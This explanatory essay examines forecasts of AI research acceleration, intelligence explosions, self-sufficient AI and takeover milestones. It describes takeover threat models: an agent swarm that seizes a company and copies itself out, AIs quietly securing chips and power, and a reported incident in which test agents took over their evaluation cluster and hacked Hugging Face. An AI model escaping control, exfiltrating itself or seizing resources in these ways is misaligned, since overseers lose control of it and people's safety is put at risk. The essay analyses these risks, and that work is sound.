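Here A is the quality of the software, c is a constant, λ measures how much a larger workforce adds to research output, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ − β). The ratio λ/β, called r, is the "returns to research effort". As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

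Averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies research output by 2.6 and difficulty by two, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. At that point, what would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

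The next table shows how much depends on r. It assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52% longer | 24 months | 61 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 10 months | 36 months |
| 1 | The same | 4.5 months | 23 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.6 months | 17 months |
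| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 1.5 months | 14 months |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 11 days | 9 months |

The published estimates cover nearly all of this range. The three areas had central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the 90% intervals extended below 1. Forethought, a research organisation, puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited computing power and for AI researchers getting smarter. It estimates about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had automated the research.

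The historical data could bias estimates of r in either direction. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains credited to software may have needed the extra chips, in which case r would be lower without them. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these could make r higher. The estimates also rely on crude counts of researchers, such as the number of people who published papers in a field.

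The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever. With the averages above, each doubling would take so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 19 months, which is physically impossible. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much better AI would be by then.

### What could break the loop

Computing power is the most disputed obstacle. If researchers have to test their ideas at close to the scale of the largest training runs, a bigger workforce can't run more tests on the same chips. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion would then be impossible, but nobody has established whether the tests must be that large.

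Under Cotra's square-root formula for research at Anthropic, doubling the AI workforce on a fixed supply of chips raises research input by only 41%. If chips and staff grew equally fast over the years the estimates cover, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, holding chips fixed halves λ. An r of 1.4 would then fall to 0.7, which is below 1, so each doubling would take longer than the last.

Training time could also matter, because a large run can take three months or more. In the last row of the table, the fifth doubling takes 11 days, so the company would have to improve its models without retraining them from scratch. Refining an existing model can provide some of that improvement, though it is unclear how much. Data may run short too. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. A data shortage affects AI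 research less than biology, because an agent can test a change to a program and see at once whether it worked.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and the gains then stop until AI can improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and it would look like the start of an explosion to anyone watching the pace of progress.

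They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could explode while broad ones lag far behind. Tadepalli raised this possibility about AI that automates its own research and then stalls. It matters for danger because an AI that is superhuman at making training runs cheaper can't take control of anything with that skill alone.

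### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of r describe a company that has already automated all its research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today, with people still doing part of the work. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". For the first quantity, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They take the third, about 6.5, from Epoch AI's work on its capabilities index. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, meaning that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% or so more productive.

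They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, which makes the loop about three-fifths as strong as it must be to sustain itself. But they say the figure has been rising lately, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The comparison between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 2.5-fold, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold, for the whole process. Using 2.5 raises the requirement to 18%, while using ten lowers it to 7%, which today's loop would already meet. With progress that fast, though, each gain in efficiency would probably add fewer points to the index, which would push the requirement back up. The 9% also relies on employees' reports of how much AI helps them, which tend to be exaggerated.

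A company could settle much of this from its own accounts. The missing figures include how it divides research spending among staff, experiments and the computing that runs AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not report how large that share was.

### The case for acting before the evidence is in

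Chan, Winter and colleagues think productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years.

By one estimate, OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, and an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do work that takes a person a day. An AI as good as an expert and as cheap to run as today's models would then give the company the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

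Such a workforce might develop dangerous capabilities faster than defences, particularly in biology, since a virus copies itself but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. People who no longer do the research could lose the skill to spot its faults, and a misaligned AI could corrupt its successors. A government or company that used this workforce to get far ahead of its rivals could escape the checks on its power.

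The argument for acting now holds even if an explosion is unlikely, because preparations such as emergency plans and ways to verify international agreements take years, and an explosion might leave only months. Some proponents of early action want governments to require standard reports on automated research and develop ways to slow it down. They also acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, for example by restraining every company except a favoured one.

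The main weakness of the case is that it rests on a chain of possibilities, several of them supported only by models. The people making the case describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and say there is no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. Several of them work for companies trying to automate research, so they know the subject well but also have an interest in how important it seems.

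### What would change researchers' minds

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, and the interviews show how researchers expect to recognise an explosion. Those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the question. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about a shortage of computing power.

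Participants also named milestones that would considerably change their views. The table compares some of them with what had happened by late November 2026.

| Milestone | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A time horizon of 40 hours | Reached around October if the horizon kept doubling every four months after Mythos Preview's 16 hours |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, but with flaws |
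| A new idea for post-training that AI proposes and proves at large scale | OpenAI's post-training researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named |
| Judging research ideas well in an unfamiliar field | Claude Opus 5 matched experts in a preliminary test, but on questions with checkable answers |
| A tenfold uplift for AI researchers | Anthropic's staff estimated 12-fold for its best internal model |

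If its staff are right, Anthropic passed the milestone in the last row, yet its progress only doubled. If they are wrong, the milestone was badly chosen, because the easiest way to check it is to ask the people using the AI. The researcher who suggested the milestone wanted it measured directly inside the companies, which METR has found very hard to do.

One participant, who works on forecasting, thought this problem was unavoidable. He said of red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion it is meant to prevent. The same is true of forecasts, since a 40-hour horizon is easy to check, but a researcher who expects an explosion and one who doesn't can both predict it for the same month.

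### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, usually means AI systems developing better AI systems, which then develop better ones. Cunningham and colleagues find that the term is used inconsistently, and they avoid it in their own analysis. The inconsistency matters because whether RSI has begun depends on the definition. The table includes several definitions of the intelligence explosion because writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

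| Definition | Had it happened by late November 2026? |
|---|---|
| A technology contributes to its own improvement | Yes, as with almost every earlier technology |
| AI has fully automated its own improvement (Favaro and Clark, in a 2026 Anthropic post) | No, since Anthropic found no research that AI did without people |
| AI keeps progress accelerating with no growth in staff or chips (Cunningham and colleagues) | Not on their rough estimate |
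| AI compresses years of progress into months or less (Chan, Winter and colleagues) | No, since METR put Anthropic at about twice its earlier pace |
| Capabilities become infinite in a finite time (the economists' definition of an intelligence explosion) | No, and physical limits rule it out |

Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, accepts that RSI has no single starting moment but finds it useful to speak of a point when it has "clearly begun in earnest". By then, people are increasingly out of the loop, and the acceleration should be expected to continue through what would once have been many years of progress. This definition suits the danger argument better than the first two. But it includes an expectation about the future, so two observers with the same data could disagree about whether the point has passed. The wording was still in dispute in November, when Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy,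 published a post on what to call RSI and how to approach it.

Scientists at a 2024 meeting in Beijing stated that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". An AI that writes most of a company's code is already improving its successors, and the company's staff approve the work, often after reading only the final result. Whether this breaks the scientists' rule depends on what counts as an AI improving itself and how closely a person must review the work before approving it.

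CSET found a similar split at a workshop in July 2025. Some observers took the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration were coming, while others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Even Chan, Winter and colleagues, who want governments to detect the start of an intelligence explosion, leave a precise definition of it to future work.

### Milestones and explosions can come apart

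A company could automate all its research without causing an intelligence explosion. Forethought separates the initial jump in speed, when AI takes over the work, from what happens afterwards. It estimates that software progress would at first be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. If r is below 1, progress then slows.

An explosion could also begin before there is a superhuman AI researcher, so a forecaster who watched only for that milestone could miss the start. Acceleration counts as self-sustaining if it would continue without more researchers or chips, even if the company keeps adding them. That could happen while people still choose every experiment. Revenue can also contribute to the feedback loop, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips, which are then used to build better AI.

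Progress could become dangerously fast even without a self-sustaining loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, mainly because AI's total research labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. At ten times the historical speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

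In the simple model, software can improve quickly even as the acceleration fades. Suppose software normally doubles every 4.5 months, AI makes progress eight times as fast at first, and r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last, so by the strict definition there is no explosion. Yet the software would double ten times in 11 months instead of nearly four years. METR worked with Anthropic's data for 11 weeks before publishing its assessment. In the first 11 weeks after such a jump, Anthropic's software would have doubled more than three times.

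## Milestones defined by takeover or self-sufficiency

An intelligence explosion endangers people only if the AI it produces can overpower them or operate without them. Some forecasters try to predict directly when AI will have these abilities. Their forecasts are more relevant to danger than forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive, but nobody has a benchmark for either ability.

### An AI population that could outlive humanity

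In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed forecasting a "self-sufficient AI population" instead of AGI in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. This means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Dean Ball had recently claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine profitably, but she did not think the word was worth a long argument.

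Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to operate robots that repair and eventually replace the power grid, the chips and the buildings around them. For a while they could multiply by making their software more efficient, which would let them run more copies on the same machines. After that they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres and power stations. To keep growing they would have to find new materials and sources of energy, cope with pollution from their own industry, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science far beyond what humans know.

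She prefers this target to AGI partly because it is concrete. Phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" lose people's attention, and each reader interprets them differently, whereas few people would claim that today's AI could survive a plague that killed all humans. The target also exposes disagreement that the word "AGI" hides. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, a forecast that many people who think AGI already exists would find absurd.

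The milestone depends on what companies and governments build as well as on what AI can do. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, an AI able to do the job might lack the robots for it. Cotra counts this as an advantage, because she expects chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. But the milestone then combines two questions, as the superhuman coder did. If no such population exists in 2036, it will be unclear from the date alone whether Cotra misjudged the AI or how quickly companies would put it to work.

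### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra repeated her forecast. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about robots.

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots are anywhere near good enough. Their hands lack the human hand's fine control and sense of touch, and a prototype may need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He also remembers visiting a company whose simple delivery robots worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much larger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot that can do what people do to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

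Cotra replies that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that poor AI probably limits them more than poor hardware does. If she is right, better AI would make the existing machines useful, and forecasters could extrapolate production as they do for solar panels. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have built a million after six or seven years and 100 million after about 13. If output doubled every six months, reaching 100 million would take about seven years, which is within Cotra's ten years.

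Lee's point about repairs matters as much as the growth rate. If robot production doubled every year but each robot lasted only a week, the working fleet would be about 75 times smaller than the number ever built, and it would take about six more years to reach that number.

Lee also sees unwritten knowledge as an obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work because chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. She also thinks a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Superintelligent systems might also bypass humanoid robots, she thinks, by designing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee thinks AI might eventually manage this,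 but that it could take decades.

They largely agree on what to watch over the next few years: the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how often they break. If specialised robots improved rapidly while humanoids remained few, Lee would take that as a sign that he was right, because people would still be carrying parts to the machines and fixing them.

Cotra concedes that full self-sufficiency is a late milestone and that weaker versions will probably be more useful to policymakers. One would track how many people an AI population still needs. She guesses that the number is tens of millions today and wants somebody to map the whole production chain and measure how the number falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a few people who were coerced or chose to help. If the number is 30 million now, reaching 3,000 in ten years would mean halving it every nine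 months. Lee doubts that it could fall to thousands, because the remaining jobs are scattered, and someone has to be at the mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck.

This count would give forecasters a trend to extrapolate, which the original milestone lacks, but at present they have only a guess for one year.

### The point of no return

People working to reduce AI risk may care less about when AI can survive alone than about when they lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly, which was one early definition of the point of no return. thezvi uses the term more broadly, for the point after which no human decision can change the outcome. The narrower point could come years earlier. For example, safety researchers could lose their influence because AI companies stop listening to them, while a government could still shut the companies down.

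Influence may also fade gradually. Suppose safety researchers' influence declines steadily from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037. A forecaster who puts the point of no return where half of that influence has gone will say 2032, and one who puts it where nine-tenths has gone will say 2036. They expect the same future, and their dates differ only because their definitions do. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that nobody will face a single yes-or-no moment, but thinks the idea of a point of no return is still useful. He is right, since a plan that takes effect only in 2040 is useless if nothing can be changed after 2036.

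The point of no return can also come well before AI is dangerous, because preparations take time. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, argues that AI companies' security is too weak. If a company slowed down for safety reasons, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He thinks fixing this would take at least some months and possibly six to 12, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). So if AI that could overthrow a government were a year away, companies would have to start within six months, and perhaps at once. The forecaster has to predict when danger arrives and then subtract the time the slowest essential precaution takes.

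### "Able to take over" as a target

Toby Ord chose a milestone with this deadline in mind. In *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from the valley can usefully talk about being inside the cloud or above it, and pack accordingly, but once they reach the mist they can't agree on whether they are in the cloud yet. Ord thinks AI has already reached the haze around AGI, so the concept of AGI is less useful than it was.

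His own target is AI capable enough to dramatically change civilisation. He gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because people would want most of their plans to produce results before AI reaches it. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years.

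A commenter on Ord's essay argued that his milestone too would become less useful as people got close to it. The commenter did not know how to establish that AI "could take over" and expected years of argument about it, as there have been about AGI. It is also unclear what separates the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed, and the three examples differ from one another, which adds vagueness.

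Ord agreed that his examples were vague and might not occur together, but he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the deadline by which people must have either solved alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) or paused AI development. If he forecast something checkable, such as the year in which AI could do 99% of today's remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that year relates to the deadline. He would also have to account for the last few jobs, some of which people may keep for legal or personal reasons unrelated to danger. He concluded that a measurable and uncontroversial event is not necessarily the best one to forecast.

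He is right that a checkable milestone leaves a second forecast to make, but he overlooks a benefit of making the two forecasts separately. Events will show whether a forecaster was right about remote jobs, so she can correct her errors. Short of an actual takeover, she may never find out whether she was right about AI that could take over, because the definition depends on what AI could do if it were misaligned, and nobody will run that experiment.

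Ord's date depends on whether AI must meet one or more of his three examples. Any one seems to be enough when he introduces them, but his probabilities are for AI that could take over and is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Requiring both gives a later date than accepting either. An AI in a single data centre might be able to take over before it had sped up science anywhere else, so someone preparing for a takeover could need to be ready before Ord's date. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, lists using the same words for very different things among the common errors in forecasting. In Wiblin's summary, Ord describes his milestone as the deadline for alignment and says he can't rule out its arriving within nine months, though he thinks this less likely.

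### Warnings dated in months

After METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had doubled, several researchers began to say that the danger might be months away. Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried "humanity might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". The Swedish news report *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, published by Omni, brought the warning to general readers.

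Christiano's numerical estimates changed quickly. In September, he estimated the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). In November he gave three public lectures, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), and an interview, published in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes another of his November figures. Christiano was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

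| When | Event | Period | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| November | AI takeover | One year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| November | AI takeover, if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them much | One year | Significantly more than 10% |
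| November | AI takeover, if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
| November | Misaligned AI prevents people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage | One year | Perhaps 20% |
| November | Superintelligence, if development does not slow | One year | About 33% |

The same man's estimates range from 4% to 50%. Only the rise from 4% to about 10% is clearly a change of mind, because both figures cover one year and roughly the same event. Constantin reports that he based the increase on METR's finding and on the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The 20% estimate is higher than the 10% estimate because it includes harm to people in a conflict, whether or not AI wins it.

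The table also implies an estimate of how often superintelligence would lead to takeover. If AI would have to be superintelligent to take over, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at full speed is a third, then a takeover risk above 10% means that more than 30% of the cases with superintelligence end in takeover before the year is out. That estimate depends on how badly companies would control such a system and how quickly it would act, so a reader could accept everything METR found about the speed of research and still reject it.

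Christiano said in his lectures that he had no quantitative model or comparable past events to draw on, and that any number was his subjective opinion. His estimate rose from 4% to 10% in about two months. Even for a rough estimate, that difference can change decisions, so anyone who treats it as a reason to act should know about the increase.

Others expect the danger later. Mother Jones calls the idea of AI overthrowing a government by May 2027 an outlier, and notes that two of the people issuing the warnings, Cotra and Christiano, are married. OpenAI, using a metric similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above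 50%. They agreed that even 20% is high enough to warrant a serious plan.

Zvi Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano's account is remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016 (thezvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Faster research is evidence for the new timing, but it is weak evidence about whether AI would want to take over. On that question, Christiano points to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks the agents' actions were nearly the same as those in a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

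### What "no longer in control" would look like

Lifland's warning prompted an exchange in which one person asked whether humanity might already have lost control three months earlier. That person then offered a more concrete meaning for the phrase, in which people try to shut the AI down and the AI prevents them. An OpenAI employee replied that people use the phrase for anything from extinction to a gradual loss of influence.

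Each meaning would need different evidence. Extinction would be easy to rule out in November 2027. The shutdown test requires someone to attempt a shutdown, and a system could pass it by escaping one company's attempt, without controlling a country. A gradual loss of influence might produce no confrontation, because nobody would try to take the decisions back. Observers could therefore disagree about whether Lifland's fear had come true. An uneventful year would not prove him wrong, because he expressed a worry without giving a probability.

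Christiano defines a takeover more carefully. In his definition, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" the way humans do on Earth today. An ordinary person or Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military. This definition excludes the escaped program but includes a world in which everyone survives and nobody can overrule the machines. It leaves open whether many governments acting together could still stop the AI systems, which is what someone looking for the point of no return would most need to know.

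Lifland's window also starts very early, in February 2027, three months after his warning. That is the earliest of the dates that he and his colleagues calculated for a superhuman AI researcher, so for control to be lost then, humans would have to lose it almost as soon as such a researcher existed. This could make sense if he means that a misaligned AI would be building its own successors by then, with the visible takeover still to come, but it makes much less sense if he means that AI would have defeated an army.

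### Extinction and loss of control

Self-sufficiency matters most to the argument that misaligned AI will kill everyone. An AI that killed the people who run its power stations would soon lose its electricity, so Cotra reasons that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last human. If Lee's figure of 50 years is right, that danger is probably decades away, even if AI becomes very good at writing software.

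The reasoning applies only to AI that acts deliberately and needs to survive to achieve its goals. An AI with a short-term goal, or one that started a war or released a virus it could not contain, might cause human extinction even if it could not survive without people. A disaster that killed a billion people would not require a self-sufficient AI either, because plenty of workers would be left to keep the machines running.

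A takeover requires much less than self-sufficiency. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario that Christiano described to Patel, in which a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take control of internet infrastructure and overthrow the US government. None of these steps requires AI to mine quartz or build chips. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano also expects advanced AI to be able to run manipulation campaigns, create new weapons and commandeer robots. An AI with that kind of power could force or pay people to maintain the equipment.

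Cotra accepts that AI could take over and keep robust control while still depending on people for physical work, and she warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before taking precautions. She still finds "AI able to take over" a more confusing target than self-sufficiency, because people disagree about what counts as a takeover. Self-sufficiency is her compromise between a well-defined target and one close to the danger. But someone who planned around the date of self-sufficiency would be preparing for extinction in the 2030s or later, and Christiano thinks there is about a 10% chance of a takeover by November 2027.

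Cotra's concept is also useful for the nearer danger. An AI that took over while it still needed people would be vulnerable until it needed fewer of them, so it would have a reason to secure its own chips, power and robots, perhaps in secret. She suggests watching for AI systems that take steps towards this. Investigators could look for such steps this year, whichever definition of takeover they prefer.

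## The cases compared

Every milestone involves a compromise like Cotra's between a clear definition and closeness to the danger. The table lists seven milestones from least to most relevant and scores each on whether a danger argument needs it, whether observers would agree that it had happened, and whether a trend or model can be used to forecast it. The scores are judgements, and a reader who weighs the evidence differently could change several of them by one step.

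| Milestone | Relevance | Resolvability | Forecastability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Low: people still direct the work | Low: no minimum success rate, no limit on help | Medium: success rates are rising, but OpenAI publishes them only for tasks of up to eight hours |
| One-month time horizon | Low to medium: a proxy for working alone | High up to about 16 hours, medium beyond that | High: a trend since 2019 |
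| Automated coder | Medium: research must still speed up afterwards | Low: no company will face the choice | Medium: a trend in uplift, but a guessed target |
| AI-driven doubling of progress (Anthropic's threshold) | Fairly high: acceleration is a premise of the argument about automated research | Medium: test scores show the pace but not its cause | Medium: about a year of faster progress at one company |
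| Superhuman AI researcher | High: research could continue without people | Low: another hypothetical choice | Medium to low: several methods, which share one company's data |
| Intelligence explosion | High | Low at the start, high afterwards | Low: estimates of the returns to research run from 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Self-sufficient AI, or AI able to take over | Highest | Low: nobody can run the test | Low: Cotra and Lee differ by 40 years |

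The more dangerous a capability is, the harder it usually is to forecast. Forecasting from a trend requires many measurements of the same ability, and researchers can measure only what existing systems already do to some degree. The most dangerous abilities also depend on how people respond. For example, whether an AI could seize a country's computer networks depends on who is defending them, so a test without defenders would measure an easier task.

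Researchers have long used measurable milestones in place of the abilities they care about. Early in the history of computing, they wanted to know whether a machine could think, but nobody could measure that, so many asked when one would play chess well. Programs eventually did so by searching through enormous numbers of moves, without anything like general reasoning. Much later, GPT-4 passed the bar exam but was too unreliable to practise law. Forecasters have often expected machines to master well-defined tasks like these later than they did, but they expected self-driving cars, which have to cope with real streets, much too early. Someone who uses a measurable milestone to predict when a danger will arrive could make both errors, expecting the milestone too late and the danger too soon after it.

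OpenAI's research intern does not fit the pattern, because it is less relevant to the danger and still not clearly defined. Anthropic's doubling is a more useful exception, because it is both closer to the danger than the automated coder and easier to check. Test scores can show a faster pace, but not whether a company prefers its staff or its AI.

The trade-off also disappears for the last item in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, which lists the things people's timelines refer to, from an AI with particular capabilities to the death of every human. Human extinction is clearly relevant and would be unmistakable, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

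### Six kinds of ambiguity

The milestones leave six kinds of question open, and some of them were already open for AGI.

| Ambiguity | Example among the milestones | Did "AGI" already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Success bar: how well and how often the AI must succeed | The research intern's missing success rate | Yes: definitions ranged from beating the 90th-percentile professional to doing every task |
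| Hypothetical choice: what someone would do in a situation that never arises | A company choosing between its programmers and its AI | Partly: full automation of labour depends on machines that "could be built" |
| Baseline: the starting point for measuring a speed-up | The earlier period that Anthropic's doubling refers to | Only as a question of which humans the AI must match |
| Attribution: how much of a change AI caused | METR's guess of 80% | No |
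| Who judges | OpenAI announcing that it had met its own goal | Yes |
| Who may see the evidence | Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment | Hardly: most definitions concerned systems that the public could use |

The criteria for AGI were unclear from the start. METR quotes a 1997 definition under which AGI must rival the human brain and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require human intelligence. A general and a factory manager could apply this definition to the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

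Narrower wording can still be ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise their long timelines once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. According to Anthropic's index for August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the company's work and led 26% of it. Anthropic has passed the threshold if collaboration counts as substantial automation, but is only about halfway to it if AI has to lead.

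AI companies have different incentives when judging whether a safety threshold has been met than when judging whether AGI has arrived. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in 2025 that AI companies had enormous incentives to call some near-future system AGI, because their valuations might depend on that promise (AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*). A safety threshold partly reverses this, since a company that declares it met takes on expensive duties. The baseline is also easy to adjust. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares how much code its engineers ship with their average over several earlier years, which is easier to beat than the fastest of those years.

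The new milestones happen inside companies, often months before outsiders can use the model, so attribution and access to evidence became problems. Metaculus' question about weakly general AI requires a public announcement, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercial system, but nobody has to announce that AI wrote most of a training run. Naam uses little Anthropic data in his case against fast forecasts because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 relied mostly on Anthropic, so the two sides draw conclusions from different companies, and outsiders can't apply both methods to the same one.

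Better wording can fix problems with the success bar and the baseline. A hypothetical choice or a question of cause requires an experiment, such as making one team work without AI, and the company may refuse to run it. Disputes about judges and evidence end only if someone independent gets access. Even then, Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk from the same data.

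### The argument with a milestone in place of AGI

People who expect AI to change the world abruptly should name the milestone that they think will trigger the change and explain why, advises Helen Toner in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026). One of her examples is fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. With the superhuman AI researcher in place of AGI, the two-premise argument becomes:

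1. If nobody deliberately slows AI development, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027.
2. Within a year of its arrival, its research will produce an AI that could take control from humans.
3. Therefore, if nobody slows down, an AI that could take control will exist by the end of 2028.

Both premises now concern a system with one definition, which removes the earlier equivocation on "AGI". Nobody would assume that a system can take over a country merely because it is good at AI research.

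The second premise now needs its own defence. When it was about "AGI", it could seem true almost by definition, since a machine that matches humans at everything can presumably also plot. In its new form it combines three claims about the world. It says that research will keep accelerating on the chips the company has, that the gains will spread from AI research to abilities such as hacking, persuasion and planning, and that the resulting system will get enough access to computers, money or people to use those abilities.

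Suppose two people both give the superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027. One gives each of the three claims an 80% chance if the previous ones are true, and the other gives each a 50% chance. The first person's probability for the whole argument is 36% and the second's is 9%, although they agree about the milestone.

Outsiders have little evidence to settle that. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, which supports the first of the three claims. But according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Jack Clark expects AI to automate AI research from end to end, but says in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that this would take people into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". If he is right, the second premise is much harder to date than the first.

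Lifland and colleagues add that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that a misaligned one improving itself would put humanity in an extremely bad position. The two premises concern only whether an AI could take control, so anyone who argues from the conclusion to a catastrophe also has to defend this claim about whether it would.

A smaller equivocation could also recur. A company might prefer its AI to the world's best human team because the AI does so much more engineering, even if it chooses research directions poorly. The first premise would then be true of an AI that lacks the judgement that the second premise assumes.

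Other milestones change how much support each premise needs. For a one-month time horizon, the forecaster can support the first premise by extending a trend, so nearly the whole argument depends on the second. For an AI able to take over, the second premise is true by definition, but the forecaster has to defend the date without a trend to extend.

### Does any threshold mark the moment of impact?

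Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the new argument too, since they deny that crossing any capability threshold has sudden effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out their general view and compares AI with electricity and the internet. Their later essay contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and it had immediate effects on the war and world politics. They argue that AGI would have neither property. Companies would still have to build products, train staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies.

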